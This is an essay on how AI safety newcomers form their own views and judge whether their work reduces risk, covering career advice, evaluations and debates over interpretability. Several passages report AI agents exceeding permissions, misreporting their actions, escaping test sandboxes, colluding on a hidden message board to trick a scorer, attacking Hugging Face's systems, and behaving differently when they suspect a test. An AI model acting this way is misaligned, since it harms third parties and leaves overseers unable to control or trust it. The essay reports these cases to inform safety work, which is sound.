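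In her essay, Ada blames several obstacles that more reading wouldn't remove. She couldn't work out what the people who worried about AI believed, so she often couldn't tell whether she disagreed with them. When she asked, they tended to send her links. In discussions she slipped into an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who knew the jargon and didn't object to loose assumptions about future systems. Afterwards she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. New arguments changed what she said in these discussions but not her own intuitions. She was also afraid of the answer. Either the risk was real and almost everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, or the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave it. She eventually asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on having an opinion. They said yes, and she concluded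 that the pressure came mostly from herself.

Nanda's favourite technique is to ask researchers why, concretely, their work reduces existential risk, repeat the answer in his own words, and ask what he has missed. This might have helped with the first obstacle. The persona was presumably good at repeating things back, so it's less clear that the technique would have helped there.

Ada's confusion was useful to other people. The course's designer replied that he was often frustrated by how badly people in the field explained it to machine learning practitioners. He also rewrote a passage she had criticised, which described an AI system as "deceiving" people when they had simply misjudged its behaviour. Nanda gives little weight to improving the group's beliefs as a reason for thinking independently, but Ada's case is a fairly good example of that benefit, because someone who had deferred to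 the course would have left the mistake in place.

### What career advice asks for

Published advice differs on how much work newcomers need to put into forming their own views. The most demanding advice comes from AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk. Its article *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?* calls forming an inside view standard advice for aspiring researchers, policymakers, grantmakers and anyone else making strategic decisions. It says that without one, people can spend years on projects that don't matter, or do harm while meaning well. Its suggested reading includes Nanda's account, which says that newcomers don't have to form an inside view.

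Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, is much keener for people to get started. He thinks they should choose mainly by personal fit, or what they are really good at and really enjoy. For most pairs of jobs in AGI safety, he thinks the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one matters more to impact than any other difference between the jobs. He advises junior researchers to look for the best mentor they can find, possibly outside alignment, and says they can pick up many of the field's basic ideas as they go. He is particularly sceptical of junior people who want to do purely conceptual research, because he considers it useless until somebody turns it into code or proofs.

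Holden Karnofsky gave similar advice in a July 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He suggests collecting options that all look competitive in how much good they would do, then choosing by fit and by how much energy you feel for the work. Beyond a certain point, he says, estimates of impact are too noisy to add much. He also worries about people forcing themselves into jobs they hate because the jobs are supposed to be important.

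How much weight fit deserves depends on how much the options really differ. A simple model makes this clearer. Let t be the typical spread in the true impact of the jobs on a shortlist, and e the typical error in a newcomer's estimates, both on a logarithmic scale. If both follow a bell curve on that scale, the newcomer should shrink any apparent advantage by raising it to the power r:

r = t² / (t² + e²)

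Suppose the jobs typically differ by a factor of 2 and the estimates are typically off by a factor of 10. Then r is about 0.08, and a job that looks ten times better than average is probably only about 1.2 times better. Someone who would get twice as much done in a job that suits them should take that one. But if the jobs also typically differ by a factor of 10, r is 0.5 and the job that looks ten times better is probably about 3.2 times better, so they should take it over the job that suits them.

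Nobody has measured how much AI safety jobs differ in effectiveness. Ngo evidently thinks the difference is small for most pairs of jobs, but he also says one plan for governing AI could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. Both could be true if a first job doesn't commit anyone to a plan. A governance researcher deciding what to propose has much less reason to go by personal fit than a newcomer choosing a first job.

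Karnofsky's method also requires a shortlist of projects, which a newcomer has to get from somewhere. In the interview he offers 39 projects he would like to see happen, but a newcomer who picks from them by enthusiasm has deferred to him on the harder question of which projects are worth doing. He argues that much safety work now has clear goals, so you can get a manager, try what they ask, and find out whether it worked. But an engineer can learn that a monitoring tool catches the test cases without learning whether any company will use it. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky recommended looking at career decisions through several frameworks, because any one of them could miss something important.

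80,000 Hours' current guidance sounds less favorable to following enthusiasm. Its cofounder Benjamin Todd published a book in May 2026, which 80,000 Hours (2026) describes as a completely revised edition of its career guide, with a large new section on AI risk and on how automation should affect the skills people choose. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Todd calls "follow your passion" a trap and says engaging work, supportive colleagues and meaningful problems contribute to a fulfilling career. In another interview, summarized by Zershaaneh Qureshi, he tells people who feel overwhelmed by AI to ask what they can actually do. This advice conflicts with Karnofsky's less than it seems to, because he lets enthusiasm decide only between options that already look important.

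AISafety.info's answer is harder to reconcile with Ngo's. Its advice would seem to cover most newcomers, since choosing a field to spend years in looks like a strategic decision, but Ngo thinks many newcomers can learn the ideas along the way. Shah's position is somewhere in between. He thinks a broad inside view helps people choose what to work on, but he also considers it reasonable to defer to others when picking an area and then build a detailed view of that area only.

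### What a newcomer can leave to others

A newcomer can usually take other people's word on which problem matters most. Many people have spent years on that question, and a beginner is unlikely to improve on their answers by spending an extra month on it. A wrong choice is also fairly easy to reverse. When Nanda joined Anthropic, he wasn't sure it was the best option, but he expected he could leave within a few months without hard feelings if the work turned out not to be useful.

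The choice of mentor is similar, because someone who can't yet judge research has to rely on people who can. Nanda suggests asking how much feedback an expert gets from the world, and whether they would know if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with geometers, because geometers find out when a proof fails. By this test, a safety researcher deserves a lot of trust about whether an experiment will work, and much less about how AI will transform the world. Deferring to experts on how AI will transform the world may still be the best a newcomer can do, but their opinions are weaker evidence than Nanda suggests when he talks about averaging the views of smart people.

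Checking the expert's reasons also helps, where that is easy. Ngo originally advised newcomers against research on "natural abstractions", the idea that different minds tend to settle on the same basic concepts, because he had seen compelling critiques of its core intuitions. A commenter read the two critiques he had linked and found that both considered the core idea promising. Ngo's post now says only that newcomers overrate the research.

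Newcomers have to work out for themselves what would make their particular project fail. A mentor may see the work for an hour a week, and nobody else will look at it closely. If Bob is testing a training method on a small model, he needs to know in advance whether the result would still matter if the effect vanished on a larger one. Otherwise, when the effect vanishes in the third week, he may treat that as a technical nuisance and spend three more months polishing the small result. Ngo points out that most research directions fail, and that complicated mathematics can hide the lack of any good reason to expect success. Bob should be able to give a good reason to expect his project to succeed in a few sentences, even if he first heard it from Alice.

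He will need a more developed view as he becomes more senior. Without Alice, he has to understand the problem himself as well as do his own work. If he leads a team or hands out grants, he also has to compare directions, because his choice now determines what other people work on. One commenter on Nanda's first post, who ran offices and retreats for the field, was already convinced that AI mattered but didn't know which projects should get the limited places.

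Newcomers may eventually start deferring to Bob, just as Ada's friends were relying on her before she had formed an opinion. Nanda's vote among five respected researchers is much less informative if four of them are following the fifth, so the people whose opinions others average have the strongest reason to form those opinions independently.

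## An evaluation engineer tracing a test result to a decision

An evaluation engineer's work lowers AI risk only if someone acts differently because of a test result, since the tests themselves don't make a model safer. That person is usually an executive she rarely meets.

Backchaining helps here because it starts with the executive's decision and works back to the test. The worker with the Australian security form, who recommends the method, first checks whether a project could help keep humanity from wiping itself out with superintelligent AI. It could do so by making it more likely that somebody builds the AI safely, or less likely that somebody builds it unsafely. A project that does neither isn't worth planning in detail. Evaluations qualify because a company that knows its model is dangerous may hold it back.

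Suppose the engineer tests for biological risk, meaning the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. If she starts with what she already knows how to do, she might write 500 multiple-choice questions on virology, since a computer can mark them. The next model scores 78%, up from 71% for the last one, and nobody at the release meeting knows what to do about it. If she starts with the decision the meeting has to make, she first asks what finding would make an executive hold back a finished model. One such finding might be that people with no training in biology get much further with the model than with a search engine. Testing for that is slower and costs more, but an executive can act on the result, particularly if the company agreed beforehand what it would do at each level of danger.

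### Why one detailed story is enough

The method calls for at least one concrete story about how the work leads to a good outcome. The details make the story unlikely to happen exactly as told, but they give other people something to check. A claim like "our evaluations will inform decision-makers" is too vague to check. If the engineer says that the head of safety will take her result to the chief executive in the week before a release, a colleague can point out that the chief executive approves releases a month earlier.

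*A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (2018) is an example of a plan without these connecting details. It lists several beliefs, including that alignment is hard and that people won't know when AGI is coming until it is less than two years away. Its recommendations include preferring technical work to politics and keeping governments out of AI projects in the long run. One commenter replied that only the advice to work on AI safety had anything to do with the beliefs. Another argued that a technical method for containing a powerful AI is useless if other people have reasons to let theirs out. Writing down who would have to keep the AI contained, and why they would do it, might have revealed that problem sooner.

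Failing to find even one story is a bad sign because the story only has to be possible. Suppose, for illustration, that people can find a story for 95% of useful projects and, because clever people are good at justifying things, for 30% of useless ones. Failing to find a story should then shift the odds by a factor of 14 towards the project being useless (0.70 / 0.05), while finding one should shift them by a factor of only about 3 towards its being useful (0.95 / 0.30). The exercise is therefore better at exposing useless projects than at confirming useful ones. People who do it honestly will sometimes conclude that their work doesn't help and that they should do something else.

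### The chain for a biological-risk test

In the engineer's account, she works at a frontier AI company because she expects it to listen to its own evaluators more than to outsiders. The company worries enough about biological weapons that it might withhold a model because of that risk. Her test gives the company information about the risk that it wouldn't otherwise have.

The table breaks this into steps. The chances are invented, and each one takes the earlier steps as given.

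| What has to happen | What this assumes | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon | Models keep getting better at biology | 0.5 |
| Her test detects this | The test is enough like the real task | 0.7 |
| The people who decide on the release see the result in time and believe it | Somebody passes it on and can explain it | 0.8 |
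| They delay or change the release because of the result | Safety outweighs the cost to the company | 0.4 |
| The delay or change keeps the help away from people who would use it | They can't get the same help elsewhere | 0.5 |

Multiplying these gives about 0.06. The engineer doesn't have to go through the whole chain for every new test. She can just ask whether the company would learn something important about the danger from it, and revisit the other steps less often.

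People will probably disagree most about whether the company will delay or change the release. Well-informed people could put that chance at 0.1 or at 0.8, which moves the total from 0.014 to 0.11. The engineer can improve her test, but she has little influence over how an executive weighs safety against a launch date.

In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, an early case for this kind of work, Beth Barnes explains why somebody might build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe. They might wrongly think it is safe, or they might know it is risky but feel they have no other option because someone else will do something dangerous anyway. A reliable test can correct the false belief that the AI is safe, but other developers may still take risks, and Barnes hoped that sufficiently concrete evaluations would help with that problem too.

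### What companies did with their results in 2026

The best evidence that a company will act on a bad result is OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model exceeded its permissions and sometimes didn't accurately disclose its actions. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that it also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. OpenAI had made the model more persistent, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

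This is very close to the engineer's story, but it's only one case, and The Free Press Journal calls it a rare one. Nobody outside the companies knows how often executives have seen a bad result and released the model anyway. The test result might also have had less effect in a quieter month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

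The delay was also fairly short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. The delay reduced risk only if the new version is better at staying within its instructions.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved update, "critical" for cybersecurity. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find new security flaws and develop attacks without a human directing each step. OpenAI still released the model in September, but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

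The UK government's AI Security Institute had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In simulations, the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. So OpenAI could have taken the result seriously and still decided that its safeguards made the release acceptable.

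Companies seem to fix problems more readily than they delay releases. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

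Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gives a reason for this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A company needs a single model to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed and competence in many languages, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage others. Filters outside the model are much easier to change. An engineer who responds to a test result by requesting a new filter is therefore asking for less than one who requests retraining.

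Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. Anthropic made strong commitments in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. In the third version, from February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and, 80,000 Hours notes, mostly stopped using the word "commitment". Shah had already called weakening the earlier language sensible, because the best safety measures change and a company that wants to get out of a promise can do so anyway.

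Then, in November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the training delay was proactive and not a response to a safety or security risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to slow down, and apparently no test result forced it to. This is an encouraging sign that the company is willing to wait, but it is little evidence about whether an engineer's result would make it wait.

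Test results may have more influence than public announcements suggest. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that the companies were debating whether to keep future models inside their laboratories, but neither had announced a general halt.

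The engineer could now reasonably raise her 0.4, at least for OpenAI, but she has to decide which responses count as a change to the release. If extra safeguards count, 0.7 might be fair. But safeguards are easier to get around than a cancelled release, so the chance that the response keeps dangerous help from the wrong people might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The whole chain then still comes to about 0.06.

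### Shah's case against testing just before release

Shah thinks people in AI safety put too much effort into getting companies to test models before release. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, says Shah considers such evaluations "overemphasised and sometimes counterproductive".

Shah argues that if companies can't release a finished model until the tests are done, they have a strong incentive to make the tests quick, when slower ones might be better, because they want to release as soon as they can. He also thinks waiting for the tests gains them little, because AI abilities improve fairly smoothly. A company can test an earlier model and set its warning threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. DeepMind's safety framework has worked this way since its first version.

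Suppose danger begins at a score of 80 on some test of biological ability, and scores rise by at most 6 points between tests. A company that sets its alarm threshold at 70 can skip the test before a release, because a model that scored just under 70 last time can't be above 76 now. But if a new training method raises that model's score by 15 points, the company releases a dangerous model without knowing it. Shah considers such jumps unlikely, though progress could become much faster in calendar time once AI does much of the research, and the company would then have to test more often.

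The biological-risk engineer would still have a job under Shah's approach, since he mainly objects to tying her test to the launch date. He makes an exception for tests of what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Small changes late in training can make one version behave much worse than the last, so a company that relies on a model's good behaviour has to test the version it is about to release.

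GPT-6.1 Astra fits this exception. OpenAI shelved it because of how it behaved, and a test of an older version might well have missed the problem. So the case better supports an engineer who tests whether models stay within their instructions than one who tests their knowledge of biology.

Shah also points out that tests before a public release come too late for some dangers. A misaligned model could do more damage inside the company, where it has more permissions and staff may already be using it. Anthropic has since introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. An evaluation engineer there could use her result to inform a decision about internal use, which might come before anyone has set a launch date.

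Shah's team can't block a release at DeepMind. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, and if she agrees, she recommends against launching. Senior executives can overrule them both. But Shah says DeepMind won't launch a model with sufficiently bad results on certain tests, such as whether it will incite violence or help write a suicide note. Test results therefore seem to affect launch decisions there fairly reliably for present-day harms, though it is less clear whether they would do so as reliably for a rarer and more speculative danger.

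### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to see what they were capable of. The agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use to share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release.

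Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out why the agents had done this (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check they were worried about.

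The design of the test contributed to the problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. An engineer might include very hard tasks so that a test will still be useful for later models, without considering what a persistent model might try when it can't find a legitimate answer.

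Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They fixed some security problems and restarted the tests. The 0.8 in the engineer's chain allows for this kind of failure, in which someone has the right information but the people making the decision don't.

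The break-in hit Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI then locked away the model, delayed some of its training and tightened its safeguards. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The test went badly wrong, and it probably changed OpenAI's behaviour more than most tests that go well. This somewhat supports Cappelen and colleagues' argument that an accident can prompt people to act, but an engineer can hardly plan for an accident.

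Tests for biological risk can do harm in a different way, because evaluators may need to handle information that would help someone make a weapon, and that information could leak. Shah thinks many outside evaluators are probably less able than Google to keep it secure. Having an independent group run the test could make the result more trustworthy, but it could also make a leak more likely.

### A much longer chain

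The engineer's result can reach a release meeting within weeks. Research in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents such as advanced AI systems behave, is much further from affecting such a decision. The research group Dovetail tries to explain the connection in *How theory can help AI safety*, but admits that it is very hard to see how papers on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, will change what programmers at OpenAI type.

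Dovetail hopes its work will produce results that give engineers good reason to pursue or abandon a whole approach. It doesn't expect to produce numbers that engineers can put straight into a design, as Newton's mechanics did. Chaos theory, for example, combined with observations of the weather, gives forecasters a strong reason not to try to predict it a month ahead. Similarly, programmers often choose a method whose running time grows with the square of the amount of data over one whose running time grows with the cube. If the data doubles, the first takes four times as long and the second eight, so programmers can usually choose between them without timing either.

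One of Dovetail's hoped-for results concerns "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. For such a result to lower the risk, roughly the following would have to happen:

1. Researchers find a mathematical description of AI training that is simple enough to work with and still realistic.
2. They prove that some training method has more than a zero chance of producing a corrigible system.
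3. Further work shows that this chance is high enough to be useful.
4. Somebody turns the proof into recommendations for training code.
5. Companies follow them before they build something dangerous.

The second step alone wouldn't help a company much, since even a one-in-a-billion chance is more than zero. The engineer can see within a few months whether anyone used her result, but a mathematician could spend years on the first two steps without learning anything about the last.

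Dovetail says it is crucial for researchers to have at least some stories that go all the way to an application, but that they mostly guide their work by other means, such as the rule that understanding helps people take better actions. Ngo defends building good scientific institutions in much the same way. This defence has some merit for theoretical work, because the uses of mathematics are hard to foresee. If people could find a story in advance for only half of the useful theoretical projects, failing to find one would shift the odds against a project by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 14 in the earlier example.

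That makes it more forgivable for mathematicians not to explain how their work reduces AI risk, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two theorems. To choose, a mathematician could ask which approach an engineer would drop or take up if the theorem were true. If there is no such approach, "understanding helps" is a reason to do mathematics in general, but not much of a reason to work on that theorem for AI safety.

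### Better than what?

A sound story shows that work could help, but it doesn't show that the work is the best option. The worker with the security form suggests comparing options by picturing an archery target. If the goal is a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are in the bullseye. Their closest advisers are in the next ring, and a policy writer whom those advisers read is one ring further out. If impact falls by a factor of 5 to 10 with each ring, the policy writer has between 1/25 and 1/100 as much impact as either president.

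No data supports that range, but something like it is plausible because people in the outer rings compete for attention. If an adviser listens to ten writers about equally, each has about a tenth of the influence on that adviser. But if the adviser trusts one writer and ignores the other nine, that writer loses almost no influence at this step and the others lose nearly all of theirs. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 don't settle the matter either. It shelved one model after its own staff found problems and released another that a government institute had found worrying, but the two cases differed in the models and the findings as well as in how far the testers were from the decision.

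The model also leaves out the chance of reaching an inner ring. If moving one ring inwards multiplies a person's impact by 10, but only one in ten people who try will get there and the rest achieve nothing, trying is no better on average than staying put. BlueDot teaches thousands of people a year, including civil servants. Most of these people will individually have little influence, but BlueDot hopes their numbers will make up for distance from the inner rings.

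If the chief executive is in the bullseye of the target, the head of safety is one ring out, the evaluation engineer's manager is two and the engineer is three, which would give her between 1/125 and 1/1,000 of the chief executive's impact. But the chief executive can't act on a danger that nobody has found. The engineer matters far more than her position suggests if her test is the only one that would detect the danger, though she may matter less if four colleagues are running similar tests.

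Shah's own preferences don't fit the target very well. If he had to change careers, his top two choices would be working on scorecards that rate companies' safety practices and finding ways to speed up AI governance. Either would probably take him further from the people who decide what DeepMind releases. He isn't sure that his favourite scorecard, AI Lab Watch, is useful yet. But at the time of the interview, one man was running it, perhaps half-time, so a second person could have made a large difference.

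## Interpretability researchers revising their reasons

Interpretability research looks inside AI systems to explain their behaviour. It affects a company's decisions less directly than the evaluation engineer's tests do, but more directly than the mathematics of agent foundations. Interpretability researchers have published their reasons for the work, argued about them in public and changed them, so their theory of impact can be traced over several years.

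A neural network uses billions of numbers to do simple arithmetic on a prompt. Researchers can record every intermediate result (the model's "activations"), so the network isn't really a black box. They mostly don't know what the numbers mean, but they can experiment. In his interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda gives the example of asking a model which sport Babe Ruth played while making one part of the network behave as if the question were about Michael Jordan. If the answer switches to basketball, that part probably stores the fact.

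### Twenty arguments from 2022

In March 2022, Nanda was working on interpretability at Anthropic and had heard many accounts of how it would reduce existential risk. He spent one to three hours writing them down in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which mentions 19 arguments but lists 20. Many of the arguments overlap, and most fall into four groups.

| What interpretability would do | Examples from the list | Who would have to act |
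|---|---|---|
| Check a particular model | Audit a finished model, look for deception, check for problems partway through training | The company training it |
| Improve training | Reward models for having the right reasons, build an interpretability tool into the training process | Engineers who design the training |
| Teach people about AI in general | Speed up other alignment research, predict future systems, look for real examples of feared behaviour | Other researchers |
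| Change how people behave | Help developers trust each other, enable regulation, show everyone how little they understand | Executives, regulators, rival companies |

The list also includes "microscope AI", which means studying what a model has learned and using that knowledge without deploying the model. Another entry is that researchers may not need a theory of impact at all, since understanding these systems would almost certainly help.

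Each entry is only a sentence or two long, so most of the steps between the research and lower risk are missing. To audit a model for deception, for example, researchers have to look inside a model that behaves well only because it is hiding its aims, and find signs of this before release. The company then has to believe them, hold the model back, and do something that makes the world safer, such as training an honest replacement. Nanda thought researchers might manage such an audit while understanding only scattered parts of a model, and he saw auditing as an argument for interpretability that would apply if the work turned out harder than he hoped.

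Rohin Shah doubted the last step of this argument. He wrote in a comment that if the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If it finds something, the company holds back and a less careful one releases something similar. A year later he thought he had undersold audits, because rivals might feel less need to race against a company they know checks its models deeply.

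Another commenter pointed out that an audit helps only if the company can fix the problems it finds. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, the audit catches 80% of these with no false alarms, and the company retrains whenever a model fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that the released model is deceptive falls from one in two to one in six. But if the company's training method either always produces deceptive models or never does, with even odds, the chance stays at one in two, because a company with a bad method will retrain until a deceptive model passes the audit.

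The argument about predicting future systems depends on other researchers, who discover a mechanism in today's models and work out how it changes as models grow. From this they learn something about a larger model before anyone trains it, and the developer changes its plans. Nanda's example is induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. They appear abruptly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities abruptly too.

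Interpretability could help two developers coordinate if each is rushing because it fears the other will release something reckless. They could inspect each other's models, find nothing alarming, and slow down. This wouldn't work if they were racing for profit. It also requires tools that work on a rival's model and a way to give access without revealing trade secrets.

Nanda ran a small discussion group that rated 19 of the arguments. Its ratings put speeding up other alignment research first, auditing for deception second, prediction seventh and coordination last. He warned people not to take these quick judgements seriously.

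### Segerie's objections and the replies

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. He taught courses on AI safety and regretted steering too many students towards interpretability.

Segerie thought that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. In 2023, people audited models by talking to them and trying to trick them. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he would expect the discovery to have come mostly from ordinary prompting. Developers could also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

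He said much the same about prediction and coordination. Researchers had discovered the sudden gain in copying ability by measuring behaviour, and interpretability only showed that induction heads appeared at the same time. He thought a public statement on AI risk had already produced more coordination than interpretability probably ever would.

Shah saw interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that alignment techniques could use later, and didn't claim that it beat the alternatives at the time. For example, two AI systems debating a question might be able to criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments, or researchers might be able to tell whether a model that had done something alarming was scheming or merely mistaken. He didn't try to work backwards from these uses to choose each day's experiments. But he liked applying interpretability to practical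 tasks, because researchers who don't understand what is going on will fail at them.

Richard Ngo objected to Segerie's way of judging research. He asked people to imagine describing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo having to justify astronomy on practical grounds. He thought people in alignment reason backward too much from the outcomes they want and spend too little time looking for questions that experiments can help answer. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was reason enough to pursue it. Another commenter on Segerie's post replied that anyone who wants such an understanding should work on it directly, for instance through existing mathematical theories of how networks learn.

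Segerie also argued that looking inside a model might not reveal deception even if the tools worked. A model could be disposed to seize power given the chance without planning anything now, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for a jungle. Listing everything a model can represent would not help much either. If part of a network responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous or may just be good at recognising guns. This objection applies to both of Nanda's auditing arguments, including the one he had kept for pessimistic worlds.

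Nanda had given a partial answer in 2022. He argued that a model doesn't normally learn in training how its thoughts look from the inside, so even a skilled deceiver might not know how to hide them. If aliens were reading his mind, he wrote, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that they couldn't detect. A commenter objected that people trying to read a far more capable AI would be more like five-year-olds trying to read an adult's mind.

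Shah mostly agreed with a different commenter, who thought reverse-engineering would have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful. Roughly, a model rebuilt from the researchers' explanation would have to do as well as one trained with 90% of the original computing power. The commenter guessed that a well-known explanation of how a vision model detects curves achieved well under 10% by that measure.

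Segerie thought interpretability might even do harm, since developers could use a better understanding of models to make them more capable. This counts against the argument the discussion group had rated highest, because whatever speeds up alignment research may also speed up other AI research. Potts inadvertently supports Segerie in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which defends the field against the charge that it hasn't contributed to AI progress. One example is that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design for language models. This is a good answer to people who think interpretability is useless, but it won't reassure anyone who wants AI progress to slow down.

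Segerie also worried about false confidence, and Nanda described a case of it to Wiblin. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome when someone asked how to get to the tower. The edit seemed to have replaced the old fact, but later work suggested that it had only added a much stronger one that overrode it. If someone said they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. This matters to a developer who wants to publish a model without knowledge of bioweapons, because people can fairly easily recover knowledge that is still in the model.

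Ngo strongly disagreed with the idea that people should avoid useful work because it might encourage others to do something bad. Shah pointed out that two of Segerie's complaints, that developers could misuse interpretability and that AI systems could learn to fool it, applied to nearly every technique for building aligned models. He thought Segerie should have called the essay an attack on alignment research in general. Segerie replied that his main goals were coordination and a culture of safety, with a pause in AI development as a secondary one. So part of the disagreement was about whether anyone should be trying to build powerful aligned systems yet, which evidence about interpretability would not settle.

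Ngo did agree with Segerie that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of one advanced training course in 2023 were about interpretability.

### Several loose theories or one careful chain

In a later comment on his own list, Nanda largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He wavered over whether to think about theories of impact from day to day or just do good science and take easy opportunities to be useful. Either way, he thought it better to have several theories in mind than to work backward carefully from one that was "specific and fragile".

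This is a reasonable objection to backchaining. A researcher who has designed her whole project around one chain may accomplish little if a company's policy changes. But if 20 arguments share an early step, such as researchers learning to interpret frontier models reliably, they all fail if that step fails.

The arguments on Nanda's list don't all have the same requirements. A partial understanding might be enough to speed up other research, but the ambitious version of using interpretability in training needs a tool that a model can't learn to fool. Relying on several theories therefore offers more protection if they depend on different assumptions.

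Ngo's examples don't show how often research without a theory of impact succeeds, because people remember Galileo and forget the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Such research probably does best when the results could serve many purposes and the researcher can change direction easily. She also needs some way to tell whether she is making progress. Otherwise she could work hard for months and learn very little, even with a theory of impact.

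### DeepMind changes its approach

Nanda moved to Google DeepMind, where his interpretability team had this problem in 2024. The team spent much of the year on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that redescribe a model's activations as a mixture of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person would recognise. The team measured how closely the new description matched the original activations and improved the match, but nobody knew how close it had to be or what anyone could do with a slightly better match. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024.

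The team learned more once it asked what sparse autoencoders were useful for. It had predicted that detectors built from their features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has any information about a particular person or place. Simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

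By July 2025, Nanda had moved from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", he told Wiblin. He no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level ones. This change doesn't necessarily make the work less valuable, since a 2% chance of eliminating a risk has the same expected value as a 40% chance of reducing it by a twentieth. But interpretability is now one imperfect safeguard among several, so its theory of impact also depends on other people supplying the rest.

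That December, the team announced its change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its researchers now often start from a theory of impact and choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well. One such goal is to stop future models from acting differently when they notice they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers also choose a proxy task, which they can attempt on current models with a measurable result. Here, they would take a model that already behaves differently in tests and try to suppress the difference. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make them believe they had got closer to the North Star.

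These researchers try the simplest methods first. They can start by following their curiosity, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real. If they can't find one, they usually move on.

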